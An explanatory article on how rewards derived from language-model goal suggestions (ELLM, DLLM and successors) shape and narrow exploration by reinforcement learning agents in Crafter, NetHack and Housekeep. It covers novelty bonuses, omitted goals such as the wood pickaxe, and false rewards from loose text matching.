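# How goals and rewards from a language model narrow an agent's exploration

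## Sparse rewards, exploration bonuses and common sense

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At every time step the agent receives an observation (such as a screen image), picks an action, and gets a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as the player's death or a time limit. Training gradually changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more probable.

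The agent maximises the expected value of a discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none.

The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward the environment gives for the task itself. It is sparse when the agent earns it only through rare success, so most episodes give the agent nothing to learn from. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the examples of a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long series of movements before it gets any reward.

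An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and random action almost never completes a long exact sequence. In a game with 17 actions, the chance of hitting one particular sequence of ten is about one in two trillion. Real tasks are more forgiving because many sequences lead to the same outcome, but often more of them lead to failure than to success. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that most action sequences make a humanoid robot fall over and very few make it walk. The standard hard case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. A random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Until the agent receives a reward, every policy it tries scores zero, so training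 has no basis for favouring one over another.

### Paying for novelty

The usual remedy is a second reward. An intrinsic reward is an added reward, outside the task, meant to make the agent explore or learn useful skills. The agent then trains on a weighted sum,

$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{int}}$,

where $\beta$ sets how much the addition counts. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, showed how much difference this can make. They put an agent in a nine-room 3D maze that paid +1 for reaching the farthest room and nothing otherwise. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With an added bonus for transitions that it predicted badly, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

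Adding an exploration bonus to the task reward changes the agent's objective. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus which never fades can lead the final policy away from the best solution. Ideally the bonus is large early in training and shrinks to zero as the agent learns its surroundings.

A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward for states or events the agent has rarely met, whether or not they are useful. The simplest version counts visits and gives a reward of $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$-th visit to a state. This works when there are few states, but in a large game most screens appear at most once, so the counts carry almost no information.

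Random network distillation (RND) gets around this without counting. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network whose weights they set at random and then freeze. This target network converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent has collected so far and tries to reproduce the target's numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

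$r^{\text{int}}(x) = \|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\|^2$.

The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor's error is small on familiar observations, because it has been trained on them, and large on unfamiliar ones. With this bonus the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human. On Pitfall!, where positive rewards are even rarer, neither agent found any. RND remains a common point of comparison, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls it "already a strong exploration method".

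The RND experiments show two limits of a novelty bonus. Once the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments stayed rare in its experience. It also seldom solved the first level's puzzle of keys and doors. The level has six doors and four keys, each key opens one door, and the last two doors block the way to the exit. The agent therefore has to save two keys by passing two easier doors that would give an immediate reward, and the bonus did not give it enough incentive to do so.

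### The noisy TV

A better-known weakness is the "noisy TV" problem. If the bonus is the error in predicting the next observation, an agent that finds a television showing static can keep earning the bonus indefinitely, because the next frame is always unpredictable. Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a TV to their maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in some long runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently.

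This happens because prediction error can come from lack of experience, which more data reduces, or from real randomness, which more data doesn't reduce. RND removes much of the error from randomness because its predictor has to match a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation. But when the observation itself contains noise, each new sample of noise still makes the observation look new. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a four-room maze by adding a random number to everything the agent observed in one room. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained by the paper's goal-based method. The noise had a smaller effect on task success, which fell by about 11% with RND and 8% with the goal-based method.

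Hou and colleagues regard exploration near such noise as an open problem. They propose rewarding the agent when its predictions improve, so it gets no reward from static, which never becomes more predictable.

Even if this works perfectly, the agent can still waste time on things that are learnable but pointless. Du and colleagues mention a household agent that keeps arranging the furniture in new ways, hardly any of which a person would want. To rule these out, the reward needs some information about what is worth doing.

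### What human players bring to a game

People seem to have that information before they start. The main evidence comes from *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018). They wrote a small platform game in which the player must take a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, with a single reward at the end. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the rules or the shortest route. For each version they recruited a different group of 120 people online and told them to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but didn't explain the goal.

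| What the redrawing hid | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning of objects: plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed: enemies and spikes drawn as treats, key and door as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Which things are objects: decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| What one can stand on or climb: textured background | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
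| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All of these at once | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

People also did things in a different order. In the original, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks. So players had been using the pictures to guess what the reward was, long before they received any. In the last version their paths looked almost random, and so many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. If the quitters were the slower players, 20 minutes is an underestimate.

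The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so the comparison with a machine player used a smaller game and an agent with a curiosity bonus. Hiding meaning, objects or climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked similar, and Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its type of neural network, which treats similar image patches alike. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with scrambled ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. The comparison is rough, since the averages for the small game cover only training runs that succeeded. Still, harder-to-read pictures can't easily explain why people slowed down, because the agent read the same kind of pictures and barely slowed.

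The same paper contains a much shorter experiment in which common sense reduced players' rewards. The screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The thirty people who played assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent acting at random collected almost four times as much reward. The experiment shows that the knowledge that makes people fast can also keep them from exploring, but not how often this happens, because it used a single toy game that the researchers had built to make the point.

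### Crafter and NetHack

Most of the work on language models as a source of such knowledge uses one of two games. One is Crafter, a small, fast, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode takes place on a new map, and the agent sees only the few cells around it. It has 17 actions and must eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies while it gathers materials. It earns +1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, plus small rewards and penalties for gaining or losing health. Many achievements depend on others. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which requires a wood pickaxe made at a table. In Hafner's tests, an agent acting at random made a wood pickaxe in 0.3% of episodes, RND without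 the task reward made one in 2.5%, and human experts made one every time. None of his agents learned to collect iron or a diamond within the benchmark's limit of one million steps, with or without the task reward, though one trained for 50 million steps occasionally made iron tools. The human experts collected a diamond in only 12% of games.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 drawn in text symbols, is much harsher. The hero has to fetch an amulet from beneath more than 50 levels and escape with it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test for learning agents, with 93 actions. Successful games run to tens of thousands of turns or more. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, so memorising a route is useless. It also prints short messages about what has just happened, which appear on about 10% to 20% of screens according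 to *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023). Such a message can serve as a caption, a short text describing a state or event, from which a language model can learn what happened in a game it cannot see.

Several NetHack tasks have very sparse rewards. In the versions that Klissarov and colleagues used, the agent receives a reward of 50 only when it reaches a given dungeon level or finds the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Küttler and colleagues saw their agents find the Oracle in only one episode, which they called lucky. They also doubted that novelty bonuses would help much, because nearly everything in a randomly generated dungeon is new. The results partly support this. RND, a novelty bonus, raised the success rate at finding the first staircase by about 16 percentage points for one type of hero and lowered it by 13 for another. When Klissarov and colleagues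 moved the reward down to the third or fourth level, agents trained with RND never earned it.

### Plausibility bias and two ways to lose a solution

A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about keys, doors, ladders and monsters, and it can supply an intrinsic reward in place of a count or a prediction error. ELLM, the method of Du and colleagues, rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests, while Motif turns a language model's preferences between events into a reward. Du and colleagues say they want exploration to lean toward behaviour that is "human-meaningful" and plausibly useful. Here, plausibility bias means the tilt of exploration toward behaviour a language model judges sensible and away from other behaviour. Without this bias, ELLM would have no advantage over RND.

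The tilt can make the agent miss a solution in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is an oversight. An omitted goal is a useful goal that the language model never suggests or wrongly rejects. Suppose the model never proposes placing a furnace in Crafter, though any experienced player would. The agent then earns no intrinsic reward for that step toward iron tools. A more capable model or a fuller prompt might well restore an ordinary goal like this one.

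The other loss occurs when the solution would look senseless to most people, such as wandering through empty space when the princess is in plain view. The model may be predicting human judgement correctly in this case, and a model that predicts it better will steer the agent away from the solution more firmly.

In either case, the agent may still find the behaviour by chance and receive the task reward for it, but finding things by chance is already the difficulty when rewards are sparse. A low success rate doesn't show which loss occurred. To tell, one has to ask whether a person who knew the game would have named the missing step, and the answer depends on the person. Küttler and colleagues describe NetHack heroes who smear grease on a bag to keep their scrolls dry, or cover their own eyes with a towel before fighting Medusa. Both look absurd to a newcomer but routine to anyone who has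 read the players' wiki, which may also be in a language model's training data.

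## Rewarding an agent for goals a language model suggests

ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs", begins with a pretraining period in which the suggested goals are the agent's only source of reward. The actual task comes later. Every time step of pretraining goes through the same loop:

1. A program called the state captioner describes the current situation in words. In Crafter it reads the game's internal data and lists the kinds of objects in view, the object the agent is facing, the items it carries and any health problem, such as hunger.
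2. This caption goes into a prompt for the language model, together with the verbs the agent can use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" The model returns several short goals, such as "chop tree".
3. The algorithm deletes every goal the agent has already reached in the current episode.
4. The agent chooses an action from the screen image and the caption. In one variant it also receives the remaining goals as input.
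5. A transition captioner describes what the agent has just done. In Crafter this is simply the label of the action, such as "eat cow".
6. SentenceBERT, a smaller language model, turns this description and each goal into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If the description is close enough to one of the goals, the agent receives a reward.
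7. The learning algorithm uses the reward to update the policy.

To measure closeness, ELLM takes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Write $c_t$ for the description of the step, $g_t^1, \dots, g_t^k$ for the goals left after filtering, and $E$ for SentenceBERT's embedding. Then

$\Delta(c, g) = \dfrac{E(c) \cdot E(g)}{\|E(c)\| \, \|E(g)\|}, \qquad \Delta_t^{\max} = \max_{i=1,\dots,k} \Delta(c_t, g_t^i),$

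and the intrinsic reward is

$r_t^{\text{int}} = \Delta_t^{\max}$ if $\Delta_t^{\max} > T$, and $0$ otherwise,

where $T$ is a threshold set in advance. Because the formula takes the maximum over the $k$ goals, a single action earns at most 1, even if it matches several suggestions.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agent faces a tree, carries a sapling and can see a cow and some water. The model suggests "drink water", "chop tree", "attack cow" and "place plant". The agent has already drunk in this episode, so the filter removes "drink water". When the agent chops the tree, the description "chop tree" has similarities of 1.00, 0.35 and 0.40 with the three remaining goals. The highest similarity is above the threshold $T = 0.9$, so the agent receives a reward of 1. If it had chopped grass instead, the similarities might have been 0.75, 0.30 and 0.45, and it would have received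 nothing. It also receives nothing for chopping a second tree in the same episode, because the filter has already removed "chop tree".

### Choosing the goals

The loop above uses open-ended generation, in which the model can write any text as a goal. Du and colleagues also use a closed-form version. A program lists all possible goals and asks the model a yes/no question about each one, and the algorithm accepts the goal if "Yes" has a higher log-probability than "No". If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and "No" 0.35 (again invented numbers), the algorithm would accept the goal. This version guarantees that the model considers every goal, but it only works if someone can list all the goals beforehand. The open-ended version omits a goal when the model never writes it, while the closed-form version omits a goal when the model answers "No".

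Du and colleagues want the goals to be diverse, so that some resemble whatever task comes later. They also want the goals to be common-sense sensitive, which means possible in principle (chopping a tree rather than drinking one) and likely to matter to people (drinking water rather than walking into lava). Finally, the goals should be context sensitive, which means possible right now. For example, "chop tree" is a good goal only if a tree is in view.

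Diversity comes from the free text and from the filter in step 3. Without the filter, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else. Context sensitivity comes from the state caption, and the environment also contributes, because a goal the agent cannot carry out rarely triggers a reward. No later step checks whether a goal is worth reaching, so common sense comes almost entirely from the language model, and this reliance introduces plausibility bias.

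The filter resets each episode, so the reward does not fade over training as an RND bonus does. The agent gets the same reward for chopping its first tree in the last episode as in the first episode. This is harmless in pretraining because there is no task reward to distort.

The captions list kinds of objects but not how many there are, so one caption fits a great many screens. This limits what the model can suggest, but it also makes the method affordable, because the program can store each answer and reuse it. Du and colleagues estimated that without this reuse, queries for a run of five million steps would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. By the end of their experiments, they were making almost no new queries.

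### Crafter without a task reward

For Crafter, Du and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021. The game normally has a single "do" action, which attacks a zombie or eats a plant depending on what the agent faces. The researchers replaced it with explicit pairs of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones such as drinking a skeleton. They also made the agent's attacks stronger and cut the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one. The methods kept the same ranking without these two simplifications.

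They compared ELLM with several other rewards:

- RND.
- APT, which pays the agent for reaching states that differ from the others in its memory.
- "Novelty", which pays once per episode for every verb-noun goal the agent carries out in front of the right object, however senseless.
- "Oracle", an upper bound that pays once per episode for the goals that really are sensible and possible.

Across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, ELLM agents eventually unlocked about 6 of the 22 achievements per episode. The oracle reached about 9, and RND, APT and Novelty each stayed below 3.

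The comparison with Novelty is the most informative. Both methods reward goals expressed in words, and only once per episode. Novelty even has the advantage of an exact check instead of text similarity, but it also rewards worthless actions such as drinking a tree. Most of ELLM's advantage therefore seems to come from the language model's choice of goals rather than from describing the game in words. But the size of that advantage probably depends on the game having been changed to have 260 actions instead of the usual 17. Novelty had a huge number of worthless things to try, many of them created by that change, and a language model would have less to rule out with 17 actions.

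The prompt also helped. Its two worked examples contained six of the ten sensible actions for which the agent later received rewards. Du and colleagues therefore tried another prompt with only two example goals and more written instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. The share of suggestions that were sensible and achievable fell from 65% to 34%, but the agents did about as well in pretraining. So the examples don't explain the result, although the new instructions also gave the model some help.

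Crafter's internal data also made perfect captions possible. To test ELLM without them, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones, and lowered the threshold to 0.5 to allow for more varied wording. Over three seeds, ELLM did worse than with perfect captions, but still relatively well.

### Using the pretrained agent on a task

The next question was whether this pretraining helps with an actual task. There were seven in Crafter:

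- place a crafting table
- attack a cow
- make a wood sword
- mine stone
- chop four trees in a row
- collect water and then chop grass
- put two plants in a row

Continuing to train the pretrained agent on the new reward worked badly for every method. The agents often unlearned skills such as walking around and interacting with objects. Du and colleagues suspect this happened because the task reward came much more rarely than the pretraining reward, so the agent's usual actions suddenly looked like failures. They got better results by training a new agent with the pretrained one as a guide. The new agent usually took the action it rated highest. Occasionally it explored instead, and half of those times it took an action chosen by the pretrained agent rather than a random one.

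With this arrangement, ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven tasks. The variant that sees its goals did best on average, but Du and colleagues gave it the list of subgoals for each task, help that RND and APT did not get. Results also varied widely between tasks and between seeds.

Mining stone is the task closest to the sparse-reward problem, since the agent must first chop wood, build a table and make a wood pickaxe. When the agent got a reward only for mining the stone, every pretraining method failed, including ELLM. Du and colleagues then added a reward for each intermediate step, including making the pickaxe, a goal Codex never suggested.

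They also tested ELLM in a second environment, Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong. They used four rooms with five misplaced objects each and the closed-form version of ELLM, with text-davinci-002, a GPT-3-era model, answering the questions. The robot had only low-level actions such as turning, moving forward, picking up and placing. During pretraining, ELLM put more objects in the right place than the other methods in three of the four rooms, and its lead was largest in the two rooms where the language model recognised correct places most reliably. When training continued on the actual task reward, ELLM matched or beat the other methods.

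Housekeep's design favours this approach. Its correct answers come from asking many people where household objects should go, so the task is to reproduce common sense. Du and colleagues say they chose it for that reason, and they expect less benefit where common sense is irrelevant or hard to put into words, as in fine manipulation. The experiment shows that a language model's judgement can guide low-level movement, but it doesn't test tasks where the right answer would seem strange to most people.

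### DLLM: suggested goals inside a world model

These results are from 2023, and Du and colleagues had found that smaller GPT-3 models did worse than Codex, so trying better models was an obvious next step. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also changed the learning method. Their agent, DLLM, learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent then improves its policy on imagined 15-step sequences that this network generates.

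In Crafter, DLLM asks the language model for five goals every ten steps. The world model predicts the next observation and also the embedding of the sentence that would describe the step. Whenever a predicted description matches a goal closely enough, the agent earns an intrinsic reward inside the imagined sequence:

$r_t^{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{k} w_t^k \, i_k .$

Here $w_t^k$ is the cosine similarity between the predicted description and goal $k$, counted only at the first step of the sequence where it exceeds 0.5. $\alpha$ scales the reward, and $i_k$ measures how new the goal is, using RND on the goal's embedding, so the reward for a goal shrinks as the language model keeps suggesting it. DLLM adds this reward to the task reward and keeps each goal for the whole imagined sequence, while ELLM replaces its goals at every step.

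Liu and colleagues report gains over the strongest competing method of 41.8% in HomeGrid (a simple household world), 21.1% in Crafter and 9.9% in Minecraft. The Crafter figure needs some care, because it refers to the benchmark's score, a kind of average over the 22 success rates $s_i$ (in percent):

$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i} \ln(1 + s_i)\right) - 1 .$

The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. Raising an achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% adds about 60 times as much to the sum as raising it from 90% to 91%. After one million steps, DLLM scored 26.4, compared with 21.8 for Achievement Distillation, a method without a language model. Their plain rewards were about the same, at 12.4 and 12.6. DLLM therefore explored better, in that it occasionally reached more of the hard achievements, though it did not collect more reward in total.

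Liu and colleagues also changed or removed parts of DLLM to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Crafter score after 1 million steps |
|---|---|
| DLLM with GPT-4 | 26.4 |
| Intrinsic reward half as large | 23.9 |
| Intrinsic reward twice as large | 20.3 |
| Goals chosen without seeing the agent's situation | 19.2 |
| Same goal can pay repeatedly in one imagined sequence | 17.1 |
| Reward for a goal never fades | 14.3 |
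| DreamerV3, a world-model agent without language | 14.5 |

Keeping the rewards constant reduced performance the most. The agent did slightly better than normal early in training but much worse later, which is consistent with it continuing to collect easy rewards. Hiding the agent's situation from the language model reduced performance less. The model still had the information that the game was like Minecraft, so it suggested goals that were plausible in general, even when they were impossible at that moment.

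As with the second ELLM prompt, the share of sensible suggestions is a poor guide to how well the agent will explore. GPT-4 suggested goals that didn't fit the current situation about 39% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-3.5. But 38% of GPT-4's goals were both achievable and not yet reached in that episode, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and the agent using GPT-4 scored somewhat higher.

### How large is the benefit with newer models?

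Later papers report very different scores for ELLM. When Liu and colleagues ran it in Crafter for five million steps, it earned a reward of 6.0. In Minecraft it earned 0.3, while PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no language model, earned 4.1. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) also trained ELLM for five million steps, on a faster reimplementation of Crafter, and it earned 12.2. They used a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, but a gap this wide probably comes more from the underlying learning algorithm and other details of the set-up than from the quality of the goals.

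In the same tests, plain PPO earned 11.9. ELLM scored 28.4 and PPO 24.8, a difference smaller than the spread between PPO's runs. This is a much weaker result than the 6 achievements against fewer than 3 that Du and colleagues found. One likely reason is that PPO here received Crafter's task reward, whereas their agents received none in pretraining. An agent already rewarded for chopping wood and building a table has less need of a language model to suggest those goals.

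More specialised methods did better. Qi and colleagues built a dataset of two million preferences between goals and used it to train a small vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. Their agent scored 34.9 with a reward of 14.0, compared with 26.7 and 11.8 using the same model without this training. SGRL, from *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scored 33.8 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote its planning code. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a score of 29.6 in Crafter with a language model of only eight billion parameters.

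The dataset of Qi and colleagues contains 43 distinct preferred goals, which came from planning code that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. The training fits the small model closely to Crafter, but it also trains the model to prefer goals that came from the two larger models' code. The deepest achievements, such as collecting a diamond, remained rare.

Other successors change how the agent gets paid. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, consider ELLM too expensive and unsuitable for robots. They ask GPT-4o once, before training, to split a task into subtasks and write a program $\Phi(s)$ that measures progress in any state $s$. Apart from a bonus for success, the reward at each step is

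$F_t = \gamma \, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) .$

This is an older technique called potential-based reward shaping. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards cancel except at the ends, leaving $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, every policy gets the same total shaping reward from a given starting state, so shaping can't change which policy is best. An agent that moves towards a door and back again gains nothing. ELLM's reward lacks this guarantee, because the agent keeps what it earned for each goal.

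When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for its level of progress, its reward kept rising during training while its success rate rose and then fell. With the potential-based version, the success rate stayed stable. On two hard robot tasks, their method succeeded almost every time and the others less than 15% of the time. The "ELLM" in that comparison was a reconstruction that rewarded completed subtasks and did not query a language model during training, so the result is mainly evidence that frequent rewards work better than occasional ones.

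*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies the same formula to captions and suggested goals. A language model reads the caption, proposes a subgoal and scores how close the agent is to it, and the change in this score becomes the added reward. The formula guarantees that this reward doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent may not find that policy in the time available. Until the agent first receives the task reward, the language model's scores still determine where it explores.

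## Goals the model leaves out and rewards paid in error

ELLM gives an agent no reward for reaching a goal that the language model left out, however often the agent reaches it. Du and colleagues report that in Crafter, the goals Codex generated never included making a wood pickaxe. They warn that such gaps can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

Leaving out the wood pickaxe could hold the agent back more than most other omissions in this game, because 10 of the other 21 achievements depend on it. According to the list of requirements in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), the agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone or coal. It needs stone to place a stone, place a furnace, or make a stone pickaxe or stone sword. Iron, both iron tools and the diamond in turn depend on the stone pickaxe. *Goal-Guided Efficient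 Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* describes an achievement tree up to eight levels deep. On the path to a diamond, the wood pickaxe comes third, after collecting wood and placing a table.

An agent without a pickaxe can still unlock the remaining 11 achievements. ELLM agents unlocked about 6, so the missing pickaxe can't be the only thing that held them back.

In principle, an omitted step can still gain value indirectly. If the agent earned a reward for placing a stone, some of the credit would pass back to the pickaxe that made this possible. But the agent would first have to make a pickaxe by chance, choosing the right one of 260 actions while standing near a table with wood in its inventory. The reward for mining also weakens this route, because an action counted as a success if the agent tried it in front of the right object. Agents therefore occasionally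 earned the reward for mining stone by hitting a rock they couldn't break without a pickaxe. In those cases, having a pickaxe would not have increased the reward.

### Why the pickaxe was missing

A wood pickaxe is an ordinary thing to make, so its omission doesn't look like a bias against strange behaviour. *CrafterDojo* (2025) gives the wood sword the same recipe, one piece of wood near a table. In Hafner's tests, agents without a task reward made the two about equally often (2.5% and 2.6% of episodes for RND). Human experts made the pickaxe in every game and the sword in only 45%. They had read the instructions and practised for hours, so they knew that the pickaxe leads to the rest of the game, while the sword only adds damage in a fight. A language model with the same knowledge should favour the pickaxe too.

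Du and colleagues say that the model's errors often come from missing knowledge of the particular game, and their main prompt gave Codex little of that knowledge. It included "make" in the list of verbs but didn't list what an agent could make. Neither worked example involved crafting, and the prompt didn't mention Minecraft. The words "wood pickaxe" would appear in a caption only after the agent had one.

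*SPRING* (2023) supports this explanation. Its language model reads the paper that introduced Crafter before playing, and its sample answers include a plan to mine stone with the wood pickaxe. One answer still wrongly treats the requirements as met when the player faces iron ore with a wood pickaxe, although iron needs a stone one. DLLM's prompts also describe the game's mechanics, and Liu and colleagues report that its agents did particularly well at making stone pickaxes and collecting iron. Those agents also received the task reward, so their results can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

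The problem persists in newer models. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* describes subgoals that sound plausible but are infeasible or irrelevant in the game, and attributes them partly to a lack of game-specific knowledge.

ELLM agents usually didn't learn to make a wood sword during pretraining either, but here Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of steps. The agent has to chop a tree, build a table, chop a second tree and use the wood at the table. When the researchers later trained agents on the sword task, progress varied widely, depending on how soon each agent happened to reach the goal. An agent can therefore fail to learn a skill because it is hard to reach, even if the model suggests it.

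### Correct placements the model rejected

In Housekeep, where the language model answers yes/no questions, a useful goal drops out when the model wrongly answers "No". Du and colleagues compared its answers with the benchmark's own list of correct placements:

| Task | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 94.0% |
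| 4 | 66.7% | 87.6% |

Each object has only a few correct places, so every wrong "No" lowers the figure in the first column a lot. The percentages look like fractions of small numbers, such as six out of seven (85.7%) and seven out of eight (87.5%).

A wrong "No" also harms learning more than a wrong "Yes". If the model wrongly accepts a shelf, the agent can earn a useless reward there, but it still earns a reward at the correct place. If the model rejects the only correct place, the agent never earns a reward for putting the object there.

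Wrong acceptances also cause problems, because there are so many wrong places. Suppose a room has 8 correct combinations of object and place and 80 wrong ones (invented numbers). A model that rejects 90% of the wrong ones still accepts 8, as many as there are correct ones. The agent also gets a reward for picking up an object, but only if the object isn't already in a place the model suggested. Once a lamp is on a wrongly accepted shelf, the agent gets no immediate reward for picking it up.

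Pretraining went best in the first two tasks, where the model accepted most of the correct placements. In Task 3, the model rejected wrong placements at the highest rate but accepted correct ones at the lowest, and the agents did less well. This fits the view that missing correct placements did more harm than accepting wrong ones, but the evidence is weak because there were only four tasks, each with different objects, and some may have been harder for other reasons.

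Some of the answers counted as errors were also matters of taste. The benchmark counts putting a vase on the living-room table as wrong and putting a pan in the living-room cabinet as correct. The model suggested the vase placement but not the pan placement, and Du and colleagues considered both of its answers reasonable.

### Rewards for senseless actions

ELLM also paid agents for things that no sensible adviser would recommend. Du and colleagues sorted the goals in Crafter into four kinds and compared the share of each among the suggestions with its share among the rewards. They did this for both of their prompts:

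| Kind of goal | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, alternative prompt | Rewarded, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong for the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Lacking common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The game blocks some bad suggestions. An agent can't place lava at all, and it can't drink water when there is none nearby. But it can carry out one like "mine grass", because it only has to try the action in front of some grass.

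This blocking explains only part of the increase. If the game removed every impossible or badly timed goal and changed nothing else, the share of senseless goals under the main prompt would rise from 16.4% to about 20%. The share reached 32.4%, so agents probably carried out senseless suggestions more readily than sensible ones, possibly because grass is easy to find.

These figures come from agents with perfect captions. A learned captioner adds another source of error. It writes full sentences, such as "You collected a sapling from the ground", which rarely match a short goal exactly, so the threshold for a match has to be looser. Du and colleagues estimated how often each achievement would trigger the reward for every other one. The reward function missed a real achievement 11% of the time on average, but it often rewarded the agent for an achievement it hadn't unlocked, especially when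 that achievement shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect" with the one it had.

The reward function made both errors with chopping grass. It missed this achievement every time because the people who wrote the training captions described the result, a sapling, rather than the chopping. But chopping a tree was very likely to trigger the reward for chopping grass. Loose matching could even reward the agent by luck for a goal the model had left out, for example if the model suggested a stone pickaxe and the agent made a wood one.

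*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same weakness in models that compare images or video of the agent with a written instruction. Huang and colleagues point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" may have similar embeddings although their results are very different. In their tests, similarity often stayed high when they negated the instruction, reversed the recording, or cut out half of the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that were supposed to fetch a key received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

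A Crafter experiment tested a variant of ELLM that used fixed expert instructions instead of a language model's goals, so errors could come only from the matching. The variant scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for PPO alone and 19.7 for PPO with a novelty bonus. In this case, rewarding good goals inaccurately was worse than adding no reward. The original ELLM may suffer less because it matches two short texts, which is probably more accurate than matching pictures with text, as the variant did.

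### Which error costs more

Huang and colleagues argue that false rewards generally do more harm than missing ones. A false reward makes the agent seem closer to its goal than it is, and the agent then has to go back and do the step it skipped. To test this, they started with a reward that correctly detected every subgoal. They then either removed a given percentage of the subgoal rewards, or kept them all and added a small one-time reward at the same percentage of map locations. Adding false rewards reduced performance more than removing correct ones.

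The comparison is uneven, though, because a map has far more locations than a walkthrough has subgoals, so the same percentage produces many more false rewards than missing ones. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their long, very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm. If one instruction in a detailed walkthrough goes unrewarded, rewards for later instructions can still guide the agent onward. That is less likely when a language model leaves out a step because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

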